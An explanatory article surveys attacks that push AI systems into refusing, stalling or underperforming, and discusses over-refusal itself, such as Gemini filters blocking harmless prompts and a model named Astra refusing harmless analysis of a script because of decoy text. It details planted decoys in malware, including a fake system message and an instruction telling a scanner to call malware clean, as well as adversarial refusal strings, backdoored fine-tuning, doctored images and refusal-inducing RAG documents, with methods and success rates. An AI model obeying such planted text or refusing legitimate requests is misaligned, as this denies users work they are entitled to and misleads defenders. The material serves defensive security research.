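# Attacks that make AI systems refuse, stall or underperform

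## How a safeguard fails by refusing, and who gains from it

A safeguard is anything that stops an AI system from helping with harm. Developers train chatbots to decline requests for weapon designs, for example, and many also run a separate filter that can block a request or an answer. Most research on attacking safeguards is about getting past them, but an attacker can also make the system refuse users who have asked for nothing dangerous. This is a form of denial of service, the security term for making a system unavailable to its legitimate users. Related attacks use up a system's time and computing power, or leave it running but make its answers worse.

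In *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, the reverse engineer veritas (2026) describes a case from October 2026 involving browser fingerprinting, in which a website has a visitor's browser draw a picture and uses tiny differences in the pixels to help tell one machine from another. After crawling 10,000 websites, veritas picked out one such script and asked OpenAI's model Astra to untangle its scrambled code. Some functions in the script had names about lethal doses of poison, and a long run of invisible characters turned out to hide a fake system message demanding, among other things, instructions for biological weapons. veritas told Astra that the names looked like decoys against AI analysis. Astra still refused, citing biological risks, although the request was harmless and someone other than the user had written the alarming text. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did the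 job with the same prompt, even though the hidden text also referred to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, probably as bait for Chinese models. These were only a few attempts on two models, too few to show how often such decoys succeed.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a guardrail outside it. Developers fine-tune the model on examples and human ratings so that it declines certain requests in its own words. A guardrail is a separate filter or model that checks requests, answers or actions and can block them. The simplest guardrails look for forbidden words. Others are language models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels conversations safe or unsafe.

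In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) attack both kinds of safeguard with nearly the same method. They search for text that makes Llama Guard output the label "unsafe", or that makes a model trained to refuse unsafe requests output "I'm sorry". The user may be unable to tell which safeguard blocked the answer.

### Two errors and their rates

Either way the safeguard is sorting requests into two piles, so it can be wrong in two ways. It can let a harmful request through, which is a false negative, or harmful compliance. Or it can block a harmless one, which is a false positive, or false refusal. Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful:

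| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) |
| Let through | 10 (false negatives) | 882 (true negatives) |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocks, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Because harmful requests are usually rare, a guardrail with a 2% false positive rate can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 requests in 100,000 were harmful, this guardrail would block 90 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones.

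If an attacker slips a string into every request and the guardrail then blocks nearly everything, both the false positive rate and the true positive rate rise sharply. Anyone who tests the guardrail on harmful requests alone will see an improvement, because it now blocks more of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the attack success rate as the share of safe prompts that set off the safeguard, which is the false positive rate under attack.

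Researchers can also combine both errors into one score, but the separate rates show more. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences, one that randomly perturbs the input and one that adds an optimized protective prompt. On ordinary traffic without attacks, these defences pushed the guardrail's true positive rate below 30%, so it missed most harmful requests, and its false positive rate above 10%, so it refused more than one harmless request in ten.

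### Refusal, delay and worse answers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes attacks on a system's availability from attacks on its integrity. An availability attack disrupts other users' "timely and consistent access" to the system. Causing refusals fits that description, and so does causing delay, where the system spends so long on planted material that the answer comes late or not at all. An integrity attack makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker. Attacks that worsen answers are mostly integrity attacks, because the user gets a reply on time but it is wrong, or poorer than the system could have given.

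Malware writers have tried to make the AI tools that security teams use to read suspicious code refuse, stall or underperform. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asks for help with building a nuclear weapon, in the hope that an AI scanner will refuse and stop reading before it gets to the malicious part. A malicious package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In the Hades campaign, planted text told the scanner to report the malware as clean. The false "clean" verdict is probably the worst of these for the defender, since a refusal at least makes it obvious that the tool hasn't done its job.

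### Why over-caution makes the attack cheap

Safeguards refuse many harmless requests even when no attacker is involved. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that Google's Gemini app, after an update in late August, began blocking creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Users suspected that the filter was reacting to isolated words and ignoring the context. The complaints come from forums and are relayed by a blog that exists to document AI's downsides, so they are weak evidence of how often this happened. The blog also cites someone who tested the filters and reported that they missed explicit images. If that is right, the filters were too strict in some cases and too loose in others, and loosening or tightening them overall would fix only one of these errors.

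Attackers can exploit a safeguard's ordinary, unintended over-caution. If a filter already blocks harmless text because it contains an alarming word, an attacker doesn't need to find a special string and can simply put that word in text the filter checks.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues partly support this. When they banned a list of toxic words from their attack strings, success against the first version of Llama Guard fell from 96.3% to 81.3%, and the strings grew longer. Against Llama Guard 3, the same ban lowered success only from 98.8% to 97.6%, so sensitivity to particular toxic words can't be the whole explanation.

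Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis, collected by the security group Cisco Talos. Even the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of test runs. The earliest malware in the collection contained a two-line comment written to convince AI tools that the file was harmless and needed no analysis. Fetterman found an identical comment in nine more scripts from at least four actors. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs and takes almost no effort to copy, so attackers have reason to include it even if its chance of success is modest.

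### What the attacker controls

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. In a refusal-inducing attack, the user is the victim, so the attacker needs another way to reach the model.

Zhang and colleagues write the goal down formally. Let $f$ be the safeguard, with $f(m)=1$ when it flags a request $m$ as unsafe and $f(m)=0$ when it doesn't. Each request joins the user's own prompt $m_u$ to a template $m_t$, the fixed text that the user's software adds to every prompt. For every safe prompt $m_u$, the attacker wants

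$$f(m_u \oplus m_t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f'(m_u \oplus g(m_t)) = 1$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, $g$ is the attacker's change to the template, and $f'$ is the safeguard after the attacker has tampered with its training. A request that would have passed before the attack now fails. An attacker who can only edit the template leaves the safeguard unchanged, so $f'=f$. One who can only poison the training data leaves the template unchanged. A backdoor attack combines the two methods. Poisoned examples train the model to refuse whenever a chosen trigger phrase appears, and the attacker then plants that phrase in the template.

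The template route is hard for the attacker, who has to exploit a software flaw that allows writing to the user's files or trick the user into installing a doctored template. Someone with that access could often just break the program. Zhang and colleagues answer that a program that refuses is stealthier than one that shuts down. That seems right, but it means the attack suits only people who care about going unnoticed. Poisoning the training data requires an insider, a compromised fine-tuning service, or a developer who downloads a bad dataset.

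Content that the system fetches is much easier for an attacker to reach. Many AI systems look up web pages or company documents before they answer, and anyone who can edit one of those can put text in front of the model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) gives the example of a planted document that leads such a system to name Bill Gates as the head of Apple. For this to work, the system's search must select the document for the question, and the document's text must then push the model towards the attacker's answer. The same method would also work if the attacker wanted a refusal instead of a false answer.

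Prompt injection is planting text in content that a model reads in order to change what the model does. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence on a web page arrives in the same form as a sentence from the user, so the model may treat it as an instruction.

An ordinary injection works when the model obeys the planted instruction, but a refusal trigger works when the model refuses. One example is the fake system message in the fingerprinting script, which looks like a jailbreak. Strong resistance to jailbreaks therefore doesn't protect against it, and might even make things worse. Fetterman recommends building analysis tools that always treat text inside a file as evidence, never as an instruction. That should help against planted orders, but it helps less when a guardrail flags dangerous topics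 wherever they appear, including in evidence.

### Who gains

Hiding malware is the best-documented motive so far, and it harms whoever was relying on the scan. Other people want AI systems to leave their work alone. Whoever wrote the fingerprinting script presumably didn't want anyone to use a model to analyse it. Website owners have similar wishes, and TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* describes a font made for them by a Brazilian design studio and a Danish type foundry. The font garbles the model's input rather than provoking a refusal, but the aim is similar. Many people would call using it self-defence rather than an attack.

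Censorship is another possible use. A model with a backdoor triggered by the name of a person or event will refuse to discuss that subject but behave normally otherwise, so most users will never notice. A business could also try to make a rival's assistant refuse to serve the rival's customers. Zhang and colleagues worry most about finance and healthcare, where a refusal can cost money or damage public health.

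### The spam filter precedent

The idea of using a filter to sabotage a competitor is older than chatbots. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how to make SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, block legitimate mail.

SpamBayes learns from past mail which words are signs of spam. For each word $w$ it computes a raw score

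$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of the spam in the training mail that contains the word, and $h_w$ is the share of the legitimate mail that does. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. The filter smooths these scores, combines the most telling ones in a new message, and files the message as legitimate, unsure or spam.

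In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends the victim messages full of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. The effect is largest for rare words. For example, in a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages that contain it, the word's score is about 0.95.

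Those 101 messages made up 1% of the training mail in the experiment. When each contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, they caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. At 2% of the mail, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages, so an administrator who checked message sizes would have had a good chance of spotting the attack.

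Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack. In their example, a crooked contractor wants to keep rival bids from reaching a client, so he sends the client spam full of the rivals' names, products and employees. When the attacker could guess just 30% of the words in a target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. There were only 20 target messages, so the percentage is rough. The dictionary attack helps the attacker in a different way. A user who keeps losing real mail to false positives may switch the filter off, and then all the spam gets in.

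One defence measured how much each new message hurt the filter's accuracy before letting the filter learn from it. In a small test, it caught every dictionary-attack message and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack because that attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet. A second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to account for the poisoned scores. This kept all legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the mail.

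## Short strings that make a guardrail block harmless requests

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker adds a few dozen characters to the template on the user's side, and the guardrail then blocks nearly everything the user sends. The guardrail itself stays as its developer released it, whereas the attacks on SpamBayes corrupted what the filter learned.

How well this works depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box version, the attacker has the guardrail's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate how changing the string would affect the verdict. This is realistic for Llama Guard, because Meta lets anyone download it. In the black-box version, the attacker can only send text and read the reply, as with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues also test poisoned fine-tuning, with and without a backdoor.

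### Searching for the string

The search begins with an openly harmful request from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests. When the attacker attaches it to a harmless question, the guardrail blocks the message, and rightly so. The rest of the search disguises the harmful request while keeping the block. Each round of the white-box search goes like this:

1. The program attaches the current string to 12 harmless prompts. It uses the guardrail's gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input, to pick promising replacements for individual tokens (words or pieces of words). It tries 24 of these. The step comes from GCG, a well-known algorithm for finding jailbreaks.
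2. It makes eight shorter versions by deleting tokens that seem to contribute little to the verdict, judging by the attention values in the model's last layer. (The formula in the paper's appendix would delete the most influential tokens instead, which is probably a slip.)
3. It throws out every candidate that fails to trigger a block on more than 60% of the harmless prompts.
4. From what remains, it keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, a score that combines effectiveness with stealth.

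At the end, the program returns the best string from any round. For a string $a$, a starting request $a_0$ and a set $M$ of harmless prompts, the loss is

$$L(a) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} -\log p(\text{unsafe} \mid m \oplus a) \; + \; w_1\,\text{length}(a)^2 \; + \; w_2\,\text{similarity}(a, a_0)$$

The first term is small when the guardrail is likely to output "unsafe". The second penalizes long strings, and the third penalizes strings whose meaning is still close to the original harmful request.

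Zhang and colleagues set $w_1$ to 0.0001 and $w_2$ to 0.1. The length of a 70-character string therefore adds 0.49 to the loss, while that of a 30-character string adds 0.09. Similarity scores of this kind don't go above 1, so the third term can add at most 0.1. Shortening the string lowers the loss much more than changing its subject does. On Llama Guard 3, plain GCG produced strings averaging 179 characters, and the full method cut the average to 40.

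The finished strings are mostly nonsense, but they can contain harmful terms. One that Zhang and colleagues print names a violent crime, even though they had restricted the search to English words. When that string was added to the end of a logic puzzle about assigning seven job candidates to departments, Llama Guard 3 classified the puzzle as child exploitation.

That verdict is plainly wrong about the puzzle. But people do garble harmful requests to get them past filters, so it makes some sense for a guardrail to flag a violent word in a broken sentence, and the attack exploits this otherwise useful behavior.

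### How much the guardrails blocked

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 20 times and tried the resulting strings on harmless prompts that the search hadn't used, including general questions, programming tasks, maths, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. The table gives the average percentage of these prompts blocked when the search covered all these tasks and the string could contain any characters. Vicuna is an open chat model that refuses in its own words, without a separate guardrail.

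| Target | Attacker's access | String at the end | At the beginning | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | White-box | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna | White-box | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
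| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

Strings made only of English words caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.4% of harmless prompts, almost as many as unrestricted strings did. They averaged 30 characters. Tailoring the string to one kind of task hardly helped, so an attacker loses little by not knowing what the user will ask. Short prompts were easier to get blocked than long ones, presumably because the string makes up more of the message.

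The attack worked better on newer versions of Llama Guard, with its average success rate across the paper's seven white-box settings rising from 75.5% on the first version to 89.5% on the second and 93.2% on the third. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers pay too little attention to false positives. They may be right, but most of the rise comes from strings placed at the beginning or in the middle of a prompt. A guardrail that gets better at detecting a harmful sentence in a long message will also get better at detecting a planted one, so the rise may reflect improved detection instead. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how often each version catches real harmful requests hidden in the same places.

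### Why GPT-4o held up better

The black-box search has no gradients, so it works by trial and error. It replaces words at random, deletes them, or cuts the string in two and swaps the halves, then checks how many of 20 harmless prompts the guardrail blocks with the new string. Deleting words was the easiest way to lower the loss, so the final strings were only about 12 characters long on Llama Guard 3, and weaker than the white-box ones.

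GPT-4o refused at most 15.5% of harmless prompts under this attack. Strings that worked on Llama Guard 3 had a success rate of only 0.7% when copied to GPT-4o. The same strings made Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, block 65.8% of prompts and Vicuna block 54.8%, but the first Llama Guard blocked only 27.8%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons, and that meaningless text is less likely to disrupt a chain of thought. This is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense. It normally answers directly, without first working through a problem at length. They also didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, which they would need to do to support the claim.

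GPT-4o's lower refusal rate may have more mundane explanations than better reasoning. GPT-4o faced only the weaker, black-box attack. The search also drew its replacement words from a list of words that appeared often in the white-box attacks on open models, and these may work poorly on GPT-4o. These factors can't fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5 faced the same kind of search and refused 52.7% of prompts. But GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides reasoning ability. Vicuna's 99.9% refusal rate shows how badly a chat model can do when the attacker has its parameters, and outsiders can't run that test on GPT-4o.

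Even if the hypothesis is true, it applies only to strings without a clear meaning. The decoy that stopped Astra in October 2026 was a fake system message in readable language, and Astra is a far more capable model than GPT-4o.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues carried out their poisoning attacks through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. They trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on ten examples, each a harmless question followed by an apology and a refusal. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless prompts and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. Other studies develop poisoning attacks further.

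The backdoor version used 20 examples of harmless questions. Those with a trigger sentence were followed by refusals, and the rest by normal answers. When the trigger was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless prompts and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The trigger was an ordinary, polite instruction about answering the question, so a person inspecting the template would have no reason to suspect it.

Twenty examples would be easy to overlook in a large dataset. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the backdoored models refuse requests when the trigger is absent. If GPT-3.5 also refused many ordinary requests, its owner would soon notice and the backdoor would lose its main advantage. Zhang and colleagues again attribute GPT-4o's resistance to better reasoning, with no more evidence than before.

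### Getting the string into the request

Zhang and colleagues give AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on top of language models, as a realistic target. Users can edit its prompt templates. In the paper's example, Llama Guard 3 checks requests for an application that solves maths problems. Almost every request failed when the template contained an adversarial string.

The software flaws that would let an attacker plant the string also allow much more damaging attacks. NIST's *CVE-2024-5211 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one such flaw, which Zhang and colleagues cite. It let someone with a manager's account read, overwrite or delete the program's database and other stored files, including secret keys. NIST lists denial of service and the takeover of administrator accounts among the possible consequences. The remaining reason to plant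 a string instead is stealth, but a string offers little of it, since anyone who opens the template will see a run of gibberish and can delete it.

Tricking users into installing a doctored template is more plausible, since people already copy templates from articles and forums. The attacker might also control a file that an AI agent adds to the model's input, which requires no access to the user's computer. Zhang and colleagues mention this route but don't test it separately. The closest evidence is their test of random placement, in which the white-box string still blocked 83.5% of prompts on Llama Guard 3.

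### The same attack with pictures

An attacker who uses pictures doesn't have to change the template, because users supply the pictures. In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) imagined a company that tries to make its competitors' chatbots look bad by making tiny changes to ordinary photos and posting them online. When someone gives one of these photos to a competitor's chatbot and asks a harmless question, the chatbot refuses to answer. In one set of tests, the open model LLaVA-1.5 refused more than 88% of the time, while models that the attacker hadn't targeted almost never did.

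Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, extended the idea to guardrails that check images and text together. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the picture has to trigger the guardrail whatever the question. These guardrails have an image encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers representing its content. Shi and colleagues encoded a collection of harmful images, then adjusted a harmless photo until its numbers resembled those of the harmful images as a group, while checking that the guardrail output "unsafe" for some sample questions. They limited the change in each colour value to 16 steps on a scale of 255.

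The attack succeeded more often when guided by a wider variety of harmful images. Its success rate was 38% with one image and 85% with 100. With only one, the photo apparently picked up the quirks of that image.

Shi and colleagues tested 200 everyday photos, each with ten realistic requests that the search hadn't used, such as editing the picture or explaining something in it. Four guardrails blocked 76% to 86% of these requests, and still blocked 70% to 81% when the pixel changes were half as large. The attacker could also choose which violation the guardrail reported, and about 81% of attempts to make Llama Guard 3 Vision report violent crimes succeeded. For comparison, they also ran the older method of Shao and colleagues with the larger pixel changes, and the same guardrails blocked 60% to 69% of the requests. That method has therefore worked for a second team, on models it wasn't designed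 for.

One of the four guardrails, ShieldVLM, reasons about how the picture and the text relate before it gives a verdict, so it is a better test of the reasoning hypothesis than GPT-4o. With the larger pixel changes it blocked 76% to 77% of harmless requests, against 79% to 86% for the other three. Reasoning may have helped a little, though the guardrails also differ in other ways. This is limited evidence about nonsense strings, because a doctored picture distorts what the model sees before any reasoning starts, whereas a nonsense string is there in the text for the model to dismiss. Attackers can also exploit the reasoning itself, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that draws guardrails into very long analysis.

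Doctored images made for one guardrail fooled the others at most 3.7% of the time, because each guardrail has a different image encoder. Shi and colleagues present this as useful to a competitor, who could attack a rival's service without affecting its own. It also helps companies that keep their guardrails private, since the attack needs the parameters of the exact model it targets.

Nobody seems to have published success rates for Zhang and colleagues' search on text guardrails from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *EchoGram*, a report by Schulz and Yeung (2025) of the security firm HiddenLayer. They added certain words to harmless prompts and made an open-source prompt-injection detector raise false alarms. The report gives no success rates for this and is mostly about getting harmful prompts past guardrails.

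### Why the defences fail

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences, both originally developed to protect against jailbreaks. At best, these lowered the attack's success rate to about 40%.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed the perturbation defence in *SmoothLLM*. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and uses the majority result. Changing a tenth of a jailbreak string's characters can reduce its success rate to below 1%. In the paper's example, the jailbreak string is about twice as long as the request it follows, so random changes are almost certain to alter it.

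A string that causes false positives is usually a small part of the message. Suppose a 40-character string follows a 300-character question, and the defence overwrites a random run of 34 characters, a tenth of the total, in each copy of the message. The overwritten run touches the string in only about 13% of copies and leaves it intact in the rest, so the majority vote is still "unsafe".

The random changes also damage the text the guardrail has to judge. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the true positive rate fell below 30%, but overwriting part of a short harmful request can remove the words that make it recognizable as harmful. Random characters may make a harmless request look suspicious, which would help explain a false positive rate above 10%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) had already criticized character-level changes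 for reducing ordinary performance too much, and proposed changes that preserve the text's meaning. Rewording a prompt might well remove a meaningless string, so this would be worth trying against false positives.

The other defence comes from Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RigorLLM*. It adds a protective suffix $s_{\text{safe}}$ to the user's prompt $s$. To find the suffix, the developer plays both sides of a contest:

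$$\min_{s_{\text{safe}}} \max_{s_{\text{adv}}} \; p(\text{"Sure"} \mid s \oplus s_{\text{adv}} \oplus s_{\text{safe}})$$

The adversarial string $s_{\text{adv}}$ is meant to make the model begin its answer with "Sure", the usual opening of a successful jailbreak, and the protective suffix is meant to prevent this. The suffix therefore makes the model less willing to comply, which is the opposite of what a defense needs to do when the attacker wants refusals.

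A developer could reverse the goal and search for a suffix that pushes the guardrail towards "safe", but a fixed suffix goes on every message, so it would also help harmful requests through. The guardrail instead needs to distinguish a planted string from the request around it.

Zhang and colleagues tested only this suffix from RigorLLM. The full system, by Yuan and colleagues, also has the model judge paraphrases and summaries of the prompt, and compares the prompt with known harmful and harmless examples of similar meaning. A summary of a logic puzzle would probably leave out a few words of gibberish at the end, so the untested parts look more promising than the suffix.

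Defences for images have similar drawbacks. When Shi and colleagues blurred, smoothed or compressed the doctored images, the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision fell from 78% to between 61% and 71%. Shao and colleagues added random noise to the images, which weakened their attack but lowered the chatbot's accuracy on ordinary questions from 92% to about 80%. After they retrained the chatbot on doctored images, it still refused around 60% of harmless prompts that contained them and became noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions.

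## Planted documents that stop a question-answering system

An attacker can also affect a text-based system without touching the user's software, by planting a document where the system looks for answers. The usual lookup method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called a retriever adds the most relevant documents from a database to the user's question, and a language model answers from those documents. Most retrievers turn every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and select the $k$ documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. In most of the experiments described here, $k$ is five. The prompt usually includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the documents don't contain the answer.

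A planted document has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for the target question, and its text must stop the model from answering. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, write this as

$$d \in R(q, K \cup \{d\}; k) \quad \text{and} \quad G(q, D) \in Y$$

Here $q$ is the question, $K$ is the original database and $d$ is the planted document. $R$ gives the set of $k$ retrieved documents, $D$, while $G$ is the model's reply and $Y$ is the set of refusals. Getting the planted document retrieved is fairly easy, but stopping the answer is harder because the model also sees four other documents, some of which may contain the answer.

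Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) suggest in *Machine Against the RAG* that a business owner might plant such documents to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or that someone with a criminal record might do so to suppress answers that mention it. A refusal suits these people better than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check.

### Blocker documents tuned by trial and error

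Shafran and colleagues call the planted text a blocker document and build it from two parts. The part that gets it retrieved is a full copy of the target question. More than 97% of blockers built this way were among the five documents retrieved for their target question, and none were retrieved for any other question.

The jamming part of the document starts as 50 exclamation marks. In each round, a program picks one position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there, puts each version of the document in the database, and sends the RAG system the question. It keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a refusal the attacker has chosen, such as a statement that the documents don't provide enough information. The search took 160 rounds on average and usually ended in gibberish. The attacker doesn't need to know which model or retriever the system uses, but does need to put about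 5,000 versions of a document into the database to block the answer to one question, which the operator of a live system would almost certainly notice.

The main tests used six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They took 100 questions from each of two collections: Natural Questions, with a database of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million web documents. The attack succeeded 28% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, the retriever and the chosen refusal. Llama-2-7B was among the most vulnerable models (58% to 72%) and Mistral-7B among the least (28% to 45%).

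Some of this success didn't depend on the tuning. When the document contained only the question and the original exclamation marks, Llama-2-7B still failed to answer 22% to 24% of the questions it had answered before. For Vicuna-7B, the figure was zero. On Natural Questions, an explicit instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse often worked better than the tuned gibberish, succeeding up to 90% of the time. The argument for tuning is that it avoids explicit instructions, which developers increasingly train models to ignore.

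Blockers tuned on the small models rarely worked on bigger ones. They prevented answers to at most 13% of questions on GPT-4o mini, 9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 8% on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shafran and colleagues also tuned blockers directly against GPT-4o, using only ten questions, and prevented an answer to one of them.

The method also requires the attacker to know the question in advance. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) classifies attacks such as Phantom separately. In Phantom, the retriever selects the planted text for any question that contains a chosen trigger word, but the attacker needs access to the model and the retriever.

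### MutedRAG: forbidden text as a trigger

In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) describe MutedRAG, an attack that plants an instruction to forget the earlier details and answer a plainly forbidden question, such as how to build a bomb. They use this instruction instead of searching for a jamming text, and take the forbidden requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful behaviours. If the attack works, the model refuses the planted request and leaves the user's harmless question unanswered.

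The attack works only if the model obeys the planted instruction and then refuses a dangerous request. Many older chat models did both, because they had learned to refuse but were poor at ignoring instructions inside documents. A model that treats the planted instruction as ordinary text will answer the user.

In the black-box version, the attacker plants one text per question, again with the target question at the front. Suo and colleagues tested eight models on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The table gives the percentage of questions that five of the models stopped answering.

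| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97.1 | 68.7 | 58.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.7 | 68.6 | 44.8 |
| Gemini | 91.4 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4 | 79.3 | 25.4 | 24.6 |
| Vicuna-33B | 64.7 | 32.5 | 25.7 |

GPT-4's results vary most across datasets, and retrieval explains little of the difference. On Natural Questions, the planted text was among the retrieved documents about 95% of the time, but GPT-4 still answered nearly three quarters of those questions. HotpotQA is probably easier to attack because the retrieved documents often lack part of the answer, which makes the model less likely to keep to the user's question.

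### One document for several questions

A MutedRAG text can block answers to more than one question because the forbidden request it contains is unrelated to the user's question. The same request can make the system refuse to answer a question about football or one about tax, so the attacker only has to get the text retrieved for both.

For this attack, Suo and colleagues assume that the attacker has the retriever's parameters. A program groups target questions whose embeddings are very similar and starts a planted text with each group's central question. It then rewrites that opening, keeping it readable, to bring the text's embedding closer to those of all the questions in the group.

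On HotpotQA, 785 planted texts, equal to 0.015% of the database, targeted 4,232 questions and stopped GPT-4 from answering 78.9% of them, or more than four per text. The success rates imply that each text reached about 5.3 questions on HotpotQA, but only 1.4 on Natural Questions and 1.05 on MS MARCO. Web searches are apparently too varied for one text to closely match many of them.

### Questions the system already failed to answer

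These success rates leave out questions that the system couldn't answer before the attack. Suo and colleagues excluded 3,173 of HotpotQA's 7,405 questions, or 42.8%, and about 13% of each of the other two sets. The exclusion is right, because the attack didn't cause those failures. In one of Li and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, counting such questions as successes would have raised the rate from 76.3% to 87.0%.

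Because of the exclusion, the 97.1% for LLaMA-2-7B is a share of the 4,232 remaining questions, so the attack prevented answers to about 56% of the full set. The system failed on 43% of questions even without the attack, and a company would probably fix that before working on defenses against sabotage. The results may not carry over to a system with better retrieval.

Suo and colleagues used the same 4,232 questions for all eight models. Each model presumably fails on somewhat different questions without an attack, so a few ordinary failures may have been counted as successful attacks. This can't have affected the GPT-4 result much, because GPT-4 left only 1.6% of the same questions unanswered under a rival attack.

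In their tests, Shafran and colleagues excluded a different number of questions for each model. They excluded 51 of 100 for Llama-3.1, so their highest success rate, 73% on that model, is based on 49 questions.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these models are several generations old. Li and colleagues repeated both attacks on nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 200 questions from each collection. MutedRAG still prevented answers to 68% to 75% of questions on Llama-3-8B, so the attack evidently worked as designed, but the figure for GPT-5.2 was only 2.0% to 5.6%. Tuned blockers prevented 19.5% to 25.2% of answers on GPT-5.2.

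The repeat test also included an attack from *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025). It plants a fake safety warning that the other documents contain distorted facts, with an instruction to refuse. Li and colleagues then added their own attack, TabooRAG. The table gives the percentage of questions that each attack stopped GPT-5.2 from answering. The number after each arrow is the percentage when Prompt-Guard, a small Meta model that detects prompt injections, screened new documents before they entered the database.

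| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned blockers | 21.5 → 5.0 | 19.5 → 4.6 | 25.2 → 6.5 |
| MutedRAG | 5.6 → 0.0 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 4.6 → 3.1 |
| Fake safety warning | 25.0 → 0.0 | 8.5 → 1.3 | 87.7 → 0.0 |
| TabooRAG | 76.3 → 73.1 | 68.5 → 67.8 | 94.5 → 76.0 |

The fake warning scored low on two of the collections mostly because the retriever often failed to select it. The retriever chose it for only 36% of the questions in Natural Questions and 16% of those in MS MARCO. When GPT-5.2 did receive the warning, the attack worked more than half the time on every collection. So GPT-5.2 still follows some planted instructions, even if it ignores MutedRAG's crude ones.

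TabooRAG's documents describe an invented risk that would make answering seem irresponsible, and they contain no instructions. For the question "What tea brands are safe?", the planted text reports investigations into contaminated and counterfeit tea, mentions people in hospital, and warns that lists of safe brands give false reassurance. Most of the questions the system refused to answer can't have been borderline to start with, since GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 test questions as far from any safety risk.

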